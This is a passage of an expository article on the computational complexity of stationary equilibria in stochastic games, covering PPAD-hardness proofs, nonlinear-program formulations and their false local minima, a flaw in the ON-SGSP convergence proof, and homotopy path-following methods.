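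Each gate in the circuit becomes a small group of states in the game. If every state has its own player, these groups are easy to combine. With only two players, each must control many states, and a reward that makes a player imitate one gate can distort that player's incentives at another. To prevent this, Daskalakis and colleagues first rewrite the circuit and colour its gates, which makes the proof long.

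### States as logic gates

In 2025 Hansen and Nie found a much shorter proof. It starts from Pure-Circuit, a problem that Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, introduced and proved PPAD-complete. Every wire in the circuit must have the value 0, 1 or "undecided", and there are three kinds of gate:

- A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if both are 0.
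- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs. If the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

In all other cases, the output can take any value. The circuit can contain loops. For example, if three NOT gates form a ring, all three wires must be undecided. Without PURIFY gates, marking every wire as undecided would solve any circuit.

In the game, each wire is a state in which one player chooses between actions 0 and 1, and the probability of action 1 encodes the wire's value. A probability of at most 0.049 means 0, one of at least 0.931 means 1, and anything in between means undecided. Pure-Circuit remains PPAD-complete even if the wires can be split into two groups so that every gate has its inputs in one group and its outputs in the other. Hansen and Nie give each player one group, so if Ada controls a gate's outputs, Ben controls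 its inputs.

Players earn nothing in their own states. When a player chooses action 1 at a wire, the other player earns 1. Ada controls the outputs of all the gates that read Ben's wire, so this one reward works for all of them and the conflicts disappear. Play moves through the circuit from outputs to inputs.

In an example NOT gate, Ben controls the input state u and Ada controls the output state w. In state w, action 0 leads to u. Action 1 leads to a side state where Ada receives a guaranteed reward, say 0.65, after which nobody earns anything. With a discount factor of γ = 1/2, action 1 is worth 0.325 to her.

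If Ben plays 1 in u with probability p, action 0 brings Ada an expected reward of p in the next round, worth p/2 now. She may also earn something later. But the players alternate and she earns only in Ben's states, so her next chances come three, five, seven and more rounds from now. These are worth at most 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + … = 1/6. Action 0 is therefore worth between p/2 and p/2 + 1/6:

| Signal at u | Action 0 is worth | Action 1 is worth | Ada plays |
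|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (p at most 0.049) | at most 0.191 | 0.325 | 1 |
| 1 (p at least 0.931) | at least 0.465 | 0.325 | 0 |

This is what a NOT gate should do. If p lies between the two limits, Ada's choice may depend on the rest of the circuit, but then u is undecided, so w may have any value.

The gate also still works when players make small mistakes. In both rows, the better action is better by more than 0.13. In an ε-equilibrium, the probability of the worse action times this difference is at most ε. With ε = 0.001, Ada therefore plays the worse action less than 0.8% of the time, so her signal is still clearly 0 or 1.

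Two NOT gates that feed each other give a complete game. The circuit has three solutions: either wire can be 1 while the other is 0, or both can be undecided. The game has three corresponding stationary equilibria. In two, one player always plays 1 and the other always plays 0. In the third, each plays 1 with probability 0.58.

For an OR gate, action 1 leads to one of the two inputs at random, and action 0 leads to a certain reward of about 0.43, which is worth 0.215. If both inputs are 0, action 1 is worth at most 0.191, so Ada plays action 0. If at least one input is 1, action 1 is worth at least 0.233, so she plays action 1.

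A PURIFY gate has two output states. In both, action 1 leads to the input u and action 0 leads to a sure reward, which is 0.88 for the first output and 0.44 for the second. Comparing these with the value of visiting u shows when each output must be 0 or 1:

| | Must be 0 if p is below | Must be 1 if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.547 | 0.88 |
| Second output | 0.107 | 0.44 |

Every p is either below 0.547 or above 0.44, so at least one output is always decided.

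An algorithm for finding stationary ε-equilibria would therefore solve every Pure-Circuit problem, because the probabilities in an equilibrium of the corresponding game give the value of each wire. Hansen and Nie prove that this holds for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, when payoffs are multiplied by 1 − γ to keep them between 0 and 1. On the scale used in the tables, the limit is twice as large. The OR gate determines the limit because visiting a random input halves the signal and leaves that gate with the smallest margins.

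The low discount factor keeps later rewards from obscuring the signal, but the problem is no easier when players are more patient. If γ is above 1/2, the game can be modified to end after each round with probability 1 − 1/(2γ). A reward t rounds away is then worth γ^t × 1/(2γ)^t = 1/2^t, the same as when γ = 1/2.

For constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium is harder in these turn-based games than in two-player one-shot games. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a known algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium of any two-player one-shot game in quasi-polynomial time. No such algorithm is known for two-player turn-based stochastic games, and such an algorithm would make every problem in PPAD solvable in quasi-polynomial time.

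### Exact equilibria

For exact equilibria, the relevant class is usually FIXP, which Etessami and Yannakakis introduced. A problem in FIXP is to find a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. The Shapley update for the matching game, which maps v to (2 + v)/(4 + v), is such a function, and its fixed point is irrational.

Etessami and Yannakakis proved that computing an exact Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game with three or more players is FIXP-complete. This problem is the one-state case of computing an exact stationary equilibrium of a stochastic game. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues showed that the stochastic problem is in FIXP for any number of players, so it is FIXP-complete with three or more. With two players who move simultaneously, it is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, because this is already true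 of zero-sum stochastic games.

A function that multiplies its variables only by constants and doesn't divide is piecewise linear. If its constants are rational and it has a fixed point, it has a rational one. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding fixed points of such functions is PPAD-complete.

Hansen and Nie used this to show that exact stationary equilibria of two-player turn-based games are in PPAD. The obvious function to use isn't piecewise linear because Ben's value in Ada's states is an average over her actions, which multiplies her unknown probabilities by unknown continuation values.

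The solution is to leave the probabilities out of the update. In each of Ada's states, her new value is that of her best action. Ben's new value may be any number between the lowest and highest values that her best actions give him. When Ada holds the token in the token game, keeping it and sending it are both worth 4 to her, but keeping it is worth 4 to Ben and sending it is worth 6. His new value may therefore be anything from 4 to 6, which includes the equilibrium value of 16/3. Piecewise-linear operations can carry out this update. Once the values no longer change, the linear program described earlier recovers the probabilities.

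Together with the hardness result, this makes the problem PPAD-complete. It also means that every two-player turn-based game with rational data has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities, even though zero-sum games with simultaneous moves may not have one.

With three players, Ada must use the same probabilities to produce both Ben's value and a third player's, so choosing the two values separately no longer works. Hansen and Nie construct three-player turn-based games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational. In a version with simpler payoffs, Ada, Ben and Cleo sit in a circle, and γ is 1/2. The player holding a token can stop or pass it to the next player, which pays nothing. Stopping ends the game and pays 1 to the player who stops, 4 to the player before them in the circle and nothing to the third.

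If Ada passes and Ben stops, she gets 4 one round later, which is worth 2 now, more than the 1 she gets by stopping. If Ben passes too, she can expect very little. No player can use a pure strategy in equilibrium. If Ada always stopped, Cleo would always pass to her. Ben would then stop rather than pass to Cleo, and Ada would do better to pass. If Ada always passed, Cleo would always stop, so Ben would pass to Cleo and Ada would do better to stop.

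Each player must therefore be indifferent between passing and stopping. If Ben passes with probability b and Cleo with probability c, Ada is indifferent when

1 = 2(1 − b) + bc/8, or b = 8/(16 − c).

The term bc/8 accounts for the token coming back to her three rounds later. The same formula gives Cleo's probability from Ada's and Ada's from Ben's. Each application shrinks the difference between two probabilities at least 28-fold, so going round the circle shows that all three are equal. Their common value satisfies x² − 16x + 8 = 0, so each player passes with probability 8 − 2√14, or about 0.517.

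In Hansen and Nie's own version, the payoffs depend on a whole number a, and √a appears in the equilibrium. Adding a fourth player makes finding an exact stationary equilibrium as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number t. She chooses between a sure reward and a lottery that starts one of several three-player games, in which her payoff depends on who stops. Hansen and Nie set the odds and the sure reward so that the lottery is better exactly when the sum of the roots exceeds t, so her choice in any exact stationary equilibrium shows whether it does. If the sum equals t, she could choose either, but a polynomial-time test can detect that case in advance.

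Hansen and Nie leave open whether turn-based games with three or more players are FIXP-hard.

### Why correlation doesn't help

In one-shot games, letting a referee coordinate the players makes an equilibrium much easier to compute. The weakest common form of coordinated equilibrium is the coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to a different strategy. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time when the game is given as a table of payoffs.

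In a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a stochastic game, the referee has one fixed distribution for each state and makes a new draw every round. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that the referee is unnecessary in a turn-based game. Only one player has a choice in each state, so there are no actions to coordinate, and she can randomize over her own actions herself. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria and stationary Nash equilibria are therefore the same in these games, and so are all the notions of correlated equilibrium in between. In the token game, the referee can only tell Ada to send 2/3 of the time and Ben to send 5/12 of the time.

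Linking Ada's action in one round to Ben's in the next could help, but the referee would have to remember what happened earlier, which a stationary rule does not allow.

Turn-based games are a special case of stochastic games, so finding stationary coarse correlated equilibria is PPAD-hard in general. Learning them from play is also PPAD-hard, because if players could do it efficiently, a computer given the game could efficiently find an equilibrium by simulating them.

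Correlation can also fail to help in one-shot games if the players choose from a continuum of actions. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an imitation game. Ada picks a point x in a high-dimensional cube and Ben picks a point y. Ada loses the squared distance between x and y, and Ben loses the squared distance between y and f(x), where f is a given function. In a pure Nash equilibrium x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f.

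Suppose a referee recommends a point to each player. When Ada receives x, her best choice is the average of the points y that Ben may have received. When Ben receives y, his best choice is the average of f(x) over the points x that Ada may have received. In a correlated equilibrium, each point recommended to Ada is therefore an average of values of f at points recommended to her. Anagnostides and colleagues call a collection of points with this property a fixed set. They prove that finding one is PPAD-hard when the number of points may grow only polynomially with the dimension and the error must be polynomially small. In stochastic games, by contrast, stationary correlated equilibria are hard to find even with two actions per state and a constant error.

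### A fixed starting point and the PCP conjecture

The hardness results so far are for ε-equilibria in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, whatever the starting state. A weaker condition limits only the average gain over a given probability distribution of starting states.

Suppose play is equally likely to start in any of S states. A best response does at least as well as the original strategy from every state, so if its average gain is at most c/S, its gain from each state is at most c. Daskalakis and colleagues use this argument to show that the weaker condition, which bounds only the average gain, doesn't make the problem easy when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/S.

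If ε stays constant while the number of states grows, an average gain below ε allows a player to do badly from a small fraction of the states. Some gates in the corresponding circuit may then fail completely. To show this version is hard, Daskalakis and colleagues had to assume that generalized circuits remain PPAD-hard even if a constant fraction δ of the gates may fail.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed this assumption in 2016 as the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. The name comes from the PCP theorem, which shows that for NP problems, satisfying nearly all the constraints can be as hard as satisfying all of them. The conjecture is only that the circuit problem is PPAD-hard for some positive constants ε and δ. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that δ can't be above 1/5 unless every problem in PPAD is solvable in polynomial time.

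On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a paper that offers a proof of the conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists it as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD. "Quasilinear" means that the circuit is only slightly longer than the End of the Line problem it comes from. PPAD-hardness allows the circuit to be polynomially longer, so the theorem would cover the form of the conjecture that Daskalakis and colleagues assumed. If the proof is correct, finding stationary equilibria from a fixed starting distribution is PPAD-hard for some constant ε, with or without correlation. Anagnostides and colleagues, who need the conjecture for one of their results, still state that result as conditional until human experts verify the proof.

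The exact formulation of the conjecture makes little difference. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* that the version for generalized circuits is equivalent to two versions for Pure-Circuit, although the fraction of gates that may fail can differ between them.

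## Equilibrium as the zero of a nonlinear program

In a two-player turn-based game, linear programming can recover equilibrium strategies from the state values, but an algorithm has to find those values first. A nonlinear program can include both the values and the strategies as variables. Its objective is never negative, and it equals zero exactly at the stationary equilibria.

The program is best known from Filar and Vrieze's textbook *Competitive Markov Decision Processes*. *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games* (Filar, Schultz and colleagues, 1991) proved its main properties for any number of players. That work built on a quadratic program that Mangasarian and Stone wrote in 1964 for two-player one-shot games. The quadratic program's maximum is zero, and its optimal solutions are the Nash equilibria. Lemke and Howson's algorithm soon replaced it because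 the algorithm always finds an equilibrium in finitely many steps. But the algorithm is hard to extend to more players, while the quadratic program extends easily by using polynomials of higher degree.

### The program and its error bound

Write r_i(s, π) for player i's expected reward in state s under a stationary profile π, and P(s′ | s, π) for the transition probabilities. The program is

minimise f(v, π) = Σ_i Σ_s [ v_i(s) − r_i(s, π) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π) v_i(s′) ]

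subject to v_i(s) ≥ r_i(s, a_i, π_−i) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a_i, π_−i) v_i(s′) for every player i, state s and action a_i, with each π_i(· | s) a probability vector.

If the other players' strategies are fixed, the constraints on v_i are those of the linear program for player i's MDP, so v_i(s) must be at least the payoff from player i's best response. Each bracket in the objective is the gap between v_i(s) and player i's expected payoff from one round of π followed by v_i.

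Player i's expected value under π is an average of the values of i's actions, and the constraints cap each of these at v_i(s). So no gap is negative, and f is at least zero.

If f is zero, every gap is zero, and v_i satisfies the linear equations for i's payoffs under π. Player i therefore gets v_i(s) under π and can't get more by deviating, so π is a stationary equilibrium. Conversely, take any stationary equilibrium and let v_i be player i's payoffs. Each player's strategy is optimal in that player's MDP, so by Bellman's equation the v_i satisfy the constraints and every gap is zero. Fink's theorem guarantees that a stationary equilibrium exists, so the minimum of f is always zero, and a solver that stops at a positive value has not found an equilibrium.

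The constraints are essential. Prasad and Bhatnagar (2015) point out in *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that without the constraints, every profile would give an objective of zero, because v could be the profile's own payoffs.

A small objective means that the strategies are close to an equilibrium. Since no gap exceeds f,

v_i(s) ≤ r_i(s, π) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π) v_i(s′) + f.

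Applying the same inequality to v_i(s′), and then to the values in later rounds, adds γf, γ²f and so on to the bound. So v_i(s) exceeds i's payoff under π by at most f/(1 − γ). Since v_i(s) is also at least i's best-response payoff, no player can gain more than f/(1 − γ) by deviating.

Suppose Ada always fishes lightly and Ben always fishes heavily at the lake, and let v_i be player i's best-response payoffs. When the lake is full, Ada's gap is 1/7 and Ben's is 1/3. Neither player has a choice when the lake is depleted, so that state adds nothing to f, which is 10/21, or about 0.48. The bound is then 2.38, while the most either player can actually gain is 1. The bound is exact in a game with one state where only one player has anything to gain.

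### A game with three solutions

Suppose Ada and Ben play the following game in every round, with Ada choosing the row and her payoff listed first:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both want to match, but Ada would rather match on First and Ben on Second. With only one state, we can replace each v_i by the value per round, u_i = (1 − γ)v_i, and the discount factor disappears. If Ada plays First with probability p and Ben with probability q, the program becomes

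minimise u_A + u_B − 3pq − 3(1 − p)(1 − q)

subject to u_A ≥ 2q, u_A ≥ 1 − q, u_B ≥ p and u_B ≥ 2(1 − p), with p and q between 0 and 1.

| | p | q | u_A | u_B | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play First | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both play Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Uniform play, smallest feasible values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint of the first two rows | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

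Under uniform play each player gets 0.75 per round but could get 1 by always choosing their preferred action. Each therefore has a regret of 0.25, and the objective equals the total regret, 0.5. In a one-state game the objective always equals the total regret if the values are as small as the constraints allow.

In a convex problem, the midpoint of two solutions is also a solution. Here the midpoint is feasible, but its objective value is 1.5, so the problem is not convex and a local minimum may not be a global one.

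### Local minima that are not equilibria

In the one-state program, the only variables multiplied together are the two players' probabilities. With more states, the constraints also include products of the other players' probabilities and player i's continuation values, as in the program for zero-sum games. For two players, the constraints are quadratic and the objective is cubic. Each additional player raises both degrees by one.

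The objective never multiplies a variable by itself, so it has no curvature when only one variable changes. If it curves upwards in some direction, it therefore curves downwards in another. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014) rule out Newton's method for this reason in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*.

Local minima are a more serious problem, and a very simple game can have one that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose Ada and Ben can each join a project or stay out. Staying out pays nothing, joining alone pays 1, and joining together pays 3 each:

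| | Stay out | Join |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Join | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

Joining is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to join. If Ada joins with probability x and Ben with probability y, Ada's regret is (1 − x)(1 + 2y) and Ben's is (1 − y)(1 + 2x). The objective, with the smallest feasible values, is their sum:

f = 2 + x + y − 4xy.

If both stay out, f is 2. If Ada starts joining with a small probability x, her own regret falls by x, but Ben's rises by 2x because he now misses more by staying out, so f rises by x. The same happens if Ben starts joining. If both do, the term −4xy is too small to offset the increase when the probabilities are small. Both staying out is therefore a strict local minimum of f, even though each player would gain by joining.

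If the players keep their probabilities equal, f rises to 2.25 at x = y = 1/4 and then falls to 0 at x = y = 1. A descent method that starts below 1/4 on this line moves toward x = y = 0, away from the equilibrium at x = y = 1. The players would reach that equilibrium immediately if each played a best response.

### Why zero-sum games avoid the problem

In a one-state zero-sum game, the players' rewards cancel in the objective, leaving u_A + u_B. The program then splits into the two linear programs for a matrix game.

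With more states, Filar and Vrieze's zero-sum program minimises the sum of v_A(s) + v_B(s) over all states, with the same constraints as before. It also splits in two. One half chooses Ada's values v and a strategy for Ben to minimise Σ_s v(s), subject to the constraint that, in the stage game built from v at each state, none of Ada's actions give her more than v(s) against Ben's strategy. As in the matching game, these constraints multiply strategies by values, so the feasible set need not be convex. Even so, *Stochastic games* (Janssen's 2006 thesis) gives a theorem that every local minimum of this program is a global one.

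We can see why by comparing a feasible v with the true values v*. The constraints imply v ≥ Tv, where T is the Shapley operator, so v is at least v* in every state. Suppose the largest excess is D > 0, in state s. Ben's optimal strategy for the true stage game at s limits Ada's payoff to v*(s). In the stage game built from v, the same strategy limits it to v*(s) + γD, which is below v(s) by at least (1 − γ)D. If Ben shifts a little probability towards that strategy in state s, all the constraints there become slack and v(s) can fall. Lowering v(s) can't violate a constraint in another state, because it never raises the stage payoffs there. So unless v equals v*, some arbitrarily small change reduces the objective.

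The analogous step fails in the game with the project. When Ada moves towards a better strategy, Ben could get more by joining, so u_B has to rise.

The proof in Janssen's thesis follows Vrieze and uses Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the minimum would change if each constraint were loosened slightly. Each multiplier corresponds to one of Ada's actions in one state. Dividing it by the sum of the multipliers for that state gives her optimal probability for the action, so this half of the program provides both players' strategies.

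### Long-run averages

Filar and colleagues also give a program for long-run average payoffs. Its objective sums the gaps between v_i(s) and the expected value of v_i in the next state. Rewards appear only in the constraints, which include further variables for the short-run differences between states. A stationary equilibrium may not exist in this case, but if one does, it gives an objective of zero.

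The error bound doesn't carry over to long-run average rewards. Suppose Ada is in a state that pays nothing and can wait or leave. If she leaves, she goes to a state that pays 1 forever. If she waits, she moves to a state that pays 0 forever with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays where she is. Always waiting gives her a long-run average of 0, although she could get 1 by leaving. But the program allows her to value the waiting state at 1, and the gap between that value and the expected value after waiting is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. The objective is therefore tiny even though her strategy loses her 1 in average reward. In the discounted bound, the factor 1/(1 − γ) limits the total effect of such gaps, but it goes to infinity as γ approaches 1.

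For zero-sum games with average payoffs, Filar and colleagues have a better program. Its objective measures how far a pair of stationary strategies is from optimal. For each state, it subtracts the least Ada could get with her strategy from the most she could get against Ben's. In the Big Match, Ben can limit Ada to 1/2 by tossing a coin, but none of her stationary strategies guarantees her more than 0. The minimum is therefore 1/2, so no pair of stationary strategies is close to optimal, but the program still finds the best pair by this measure.

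### Why plain gradient descent stalls

Before the 1991 paper, Breton, Filar and colleagues had tried another formulation for general-sum games in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Dynamic Games* (1985). Their program handles any number of players, and standard nonlinear programming software can solve it. According to Prasad and Bhatnagar, it has linear constraints and a nonlinear objective. Breton's *Algorithms for Stochastic Games* (1988) covers Nash equilibria, zero-sum games, and two-player games in which one player commits first.

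Linear constraints make it easier for a solver to stay feasible, but the objective is still hard to minimise. For example, if we minimised the players' total regret and required only that the strategies be probabilities, the project game would still have its false minimum.

Prasad and Bhatnagar studied what happens when a gradient method is applied to Filar and Vrieze's version. They rewrite the objective as

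f = Σ_i Σ_s Σ_a π_i(a | s) × [ slack in the constraint for player i's action a in state s ].

The gradient of f is therefore a combination of the gradients of the constraints. They found that at the edge of the feasible set, the direction of steepest descent usually points out of the set, so a plain descent method gets stuck there.

This happens under uniform play in the game with First and Second, where u_A = u_B = 1 and the objective is 0.5. The slopes in p and q are both zero, so steepest descent lowers only u_A and u_B. But the constraints u_A ≥ 2q and u_B ≥ 2(1 − p) already hold with equality, so the values can fall only if the strategies change too. If Ada plays First more often and Ben plays it less often, both values can fall, and the objective drops to 0 at the mixed equilibrium.

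A method that alternates between updating the values and updating the strategies gets stuck at the same point. With the strategies fixed, neither value can fall, and with the values fixed at 1, no permitted change of strategies lowers the objective. Prasad and Bhatnagar also saw such a method fail in their simulations.

They instead used a 1986 algorithm by Herskovits, which stays strictly inside the feasible set and turns each descent direction away from nearby constraints. They adapted it to the game in two main ways. The adapted version starts from uniform strategies and finds suitable values by linear programming. It also computes the best step from formulas for roots, because along a straight line the objective is a cubic function of the step length and the constraints are at most quadratic.

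In the test problem, two agents collect two objects on a 4-by-4 grid, with a reward of 1 for each object and a penalty of 1/2 for landing on the same square. Even this small problem has 9,632 variables and 16,676 inequality constraints. With γ = 0.75, the objective fell from about 102 to nearly zero in 278 iterations. The resulting strategies are deterministic except when the agents are close to each other.

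But the proof shows convergence only to points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a local minimum. Prasad and Bhatnagar prove that, if the gradients of the constraints are linearly independent, such a point is an equilibrium exactly when every action has either zero probability or zero slack. In the project game, the point where both players stay out meets the KKT conditions, but staying out has probability 1 and a slack of 1, so it fails this test. Prasad and Bhatnagar also give a rank condition that is enough to rule out such points, but it depends on the values and strategies at the point itself, so it is hard to check before running the algorithm.

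### Conditions for each state and action

Prasad and colleagues tried to reach the global minimum with a different descent direction. Let Q_i(s, a) be what player i expects from action a in state s if the others follow π and the future is worth v_i. Their conditions for an equilibrium are the constraints of the program together with

π_i(a | s) [ Q_i(s, a) − v_i(s) ] = 0 for every player i, state s and action a.

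These are the SG-SP conditions, short for "stochastic game sub-problem". The objective f is the sum of these products with their signs reversed. At a feasible point, none of its terms can be negative, so the conditions hold exactly when f is zero. Unlike an earlier set of conditions for two players, the SG-SP conditions don't require any gradients to be linearly independent.

Prasad and colleagues build two algorithms on these conditions. OFF-SGSP needs the rewards and transition probabilities, while ON-SGSP learns from play. Both store strategies as well as values, so the theorem that action values alone can't determine an equilibrium doesn't apply to them. In ON-SGSP, each player also has to observe the others' rewards. Prasad and colleagues cite Hart and Mas-Colell's result that players can't reliably reach a Nash equilibrium if their strategies don't depend on each other's payoffs.

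Each algorithm has two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic moves v_i towards i's payoff under the current strategies. The actor changes the strategies more slowly, so that the values have time to catch up. For each action of player i, it makes the update

π_i(a | s) ← π_i(a | s) + b √π_i(a | s) · |g_i| · sgn( Σ_j g_j ),

and then adjusts the results so that they remain probabilities. Here b is a small step size, and g_j is how much more than v_j(s) player j can expect if player i chooses a. (The algorithms use a continuous version of the sign function.) The size of the change depends on player i's own gain or loss, but its direction depends on the sum of all the players' gains.

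### What the convergence proof misses

Prasad and colleagues state that both algorithms converge to a stationary equilibrium with probability 1 if all players use them and every stationary profile keeps visiting every state. They describe ON-SGSP as the first algorithm that learns from play with such a guarantee for general-sum games. A prisoner's dilemma, repeated in a single state, contradicts the claim:

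| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is always better for the player who does it, so the only stationary equilibrium is for both to defect. But defecting always lowers the total payoff, from 6 to 5 if the other player cooperates and from 5 to 2 if the other defects. The sum in the update is therefore negative for defection and positive for cooperation. Whenever both players randomise, the expected update makes each of them cooperate more often, and play approaches mutual cooperation. Each player then gets 3 per round but could get 5 by defecting.

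The error is in the lemma meant to rule out this outcome. When an unused action would give player i more than v_i(s), the proof concludes that the objective must fall as the action's probability rises, so play moves away from the false solution. But a later lemma in the same paper shows that the objective's slope depends on all the players' gains. If the others lose more than player i gains, the objective rises and the action stays unused.

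The critic can't correct this, because it sets the values to the payoffs of the current strategies. Those values make the objective zero for every strategy profile, whether or not the constraints hold. At mutual cooperation, for example, the constraint for defection is violated. The algorithms have to remove such violations by changing the strategies, and here the update changes them in the wrong direction.

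### The test games

The two games used to test ON-SGSP wouldn't reveal this failure. The first has one state and three actions per player. It has a mixed equilibrium in which both players choose equally between their first two actions, and a pure one in which both choose the third. The pure equilibrium also has the highest total payoff in the game. Prasad and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times for 10,000 rounds with γ = 0.8, using the friend version of friend-or-foe Q-learning:

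| Outcome | Nash-Q | Friend-Q | ON-SGSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| Pure equilibrium | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| No convergence, or not an equilibrium | 95% | 40% | 0% |

In the second game, two agents move around a 30-by-30 grid and lose more the further apart they are. The game has 810,000 states, one for each pair of positions. ON-SGSP brought the agents within a 4-by-4 area after about 20 million iterations, or roughly 25 per state. Nash-Q brought them only within an 8-by-8 area after about 50 million iterations, and its strategy had not settled. Friend-Q brought them within an 8-by-8 area after only about 30,000 iterations, but it drove them into a corner and left much of the grid unexplored.

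Fifty million iterations took about 42 minutes with ON-SGSP, about 33 minutes with friend-Q and nearly 50 hours with Nash-Q, because Nash-Q solves a matrix game at every step. OFF-SGSP was too slow for a grid of this size. Using only the horizontal and vertical distances between the agents reduced the number of cases to 900, and ON-SGSP then converged in about 5 seconds.

These results show that ON-SGSP can handle a large state space, but both agents always receive the same reward in the grid game. Any change that helps one also helps the other, so the sum in the update has the same sign as each agent's own gain. The step sizes in the grid experiments also don't match the theory. The proof requires the strategies to change more slowly than the values, but after the first 1,000 iterations the step size was n^(−0.75) for the strategies and 1/n for the values, so the values changed more slowly.

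Later complexity results limit what any method based on the program can achieve. For a two-player turn-based game with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 1/2, the error bound implies that a feasible point with an objective below 0.0005 gives an ε-equilibrium with ε below 0.001. Hansen and Nie's proof shows that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so finding such a point is PPAD-hard too.

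## Following a path from an easy problem to an equilibrium

In the project game, a method that descends on the nonlinear program's objective can get stuck with both players staying out, although each would gain by joining. Homotopy methods avoid getting stuck like this by starting from an easier problem with one known solution, gradually turning it into the game, and tracking the solution as it changes. If x stands for the strategies and values, and t for how far the change has gone, the method follows a curve of solutions to a system of equations H(x, t) = 0 from t = 0, where the solution is known, to t = 1, where every solution is a stationary equilibrium.

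### Starting from fixed beliefs

*Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Herings and Peeters, 2000) gave the first method of this kind that reaches a stationary equilibrium in almost every stochastic game, with any number of players. The method extends a procedure that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten designed for choosing among the equilibria of a one-shot game.

Each player begins with a fixed belief about how the others play, called the prior and written p. At stage t of the change, player i expects the others to follow the prior with probability 1 − t and their actual strategies with probability t. The rewards and transitions that player i expects are therefore

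r_i^t(s, a) = (1 − t) r_i(s, a_i, p_−i) + t r_i(s, a)

P_i^t(s′ | s, a) = (1 − t) P(s′ | s, a_i, p_−i) + t P(s′ | s, a).

At t = 0, no player's payoff depends on what the others actually do, so the problem splits into one MDP per player. At t = 1, the prior has no weight and the players face the original game.

With three or more players, the formulas assume that the others either all follow the prior or all depart from it, and that a new random draw in each round decides which. Other versions are possible, but Herings and Peeters (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stochastic Games*, showed that only one of the versions they considered both agrees with Harsanyi and Selten's procedure for one-shot games and keeps beliefs stationary.

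Suppose that at the lake, Ada initially believes Ben fishes heavily with probability 0.8, and Ben believes the same of Ada with probability 0.4. Each should fish heavily if the other does so more than half the time, so at t = 0 Ada fishes heavily and Ben fishes lightly. As t grows, Ben gives more weight to what Ada actually does, and the probability he assigns to her fishing heavily is 0.4(1 − t) + t. It reaches 1/2 at t = 1/6, where he is indifferent. The path then moves him from light to heavy fishing while t stays at 1/6. From there both fish heavily until t = 1, so the method finds the equilibrium in which a full lake is worth 6.43.

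The other two equilibria lie on a second path. It starts at t = 1 with both players fishing lightly and runs back to t = 3/8, where Ada becomes indifferent. It then returns to t = 1 at the equilibrium in which each player fishes heavily half the time. This path never reaches t = 0, so a method that starts at t = 0 with these beliefs can't find either of its equilibria. If both players initially expect light fishing, the main path leads to the equilibrium worth 10.

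### Why the path reaches an equilibrium

In equilibrium, every action has either zero probability or zero slack, where slack is how much worse the action is than the best one. Once we fix which of the two is zero for every action, each action adds one unknown and one equation. Each player in each state also adds one unknown, the player's value there, and one equation, which requires the player's probabilities to sum to 1. The variable t adds an unknown without adding an equation, so we should expect a curve of solutions rather than isolated points.

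For some special payoffs, the equations aren't independent, and the solutions may branch or fill a surface. Herings and Peeters prove that such cases have probability zero if payoffs and priors are drawn from a continuous distribution. In all other cases, the curve continues when a probability or a slack reaches zero, because exactly one new piece of curve begins there. The curve also stays bounded, because probabilities and discounted payoffs are bounded.

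The curve that starts at t = 0 must therefore have another end. That end is at t = 1, in a stationary equilibrium, because there is only one solution at t = 0. Other curves join all the remaining equilibria in pairs, so almost every stochastic game has an odd number of stationary equilibria.

The curve has a kink wherever an action comes into use or drops out, and a program that follows it piece by piece has to change equations there. Herings and Peeters remove the kinks by replacing each probability and its slack with a single number α:

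probability = max(0, α)², slack = max(0, −α)².

When α passes through zero, one of the two quantities smoothly replaces the other, and the same equations hold along the whole path.

### Starting from random play

Eibelshäuser and Poensgen (2019), in *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method*, start instead with players who choose at random, and gradually make them more precise. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes:

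π_i(a | s) = exp(λ Q_i(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(λ Q_i(s, b))

v_i(s) = Σ_a π_i(a | s) Q_i(s, a).

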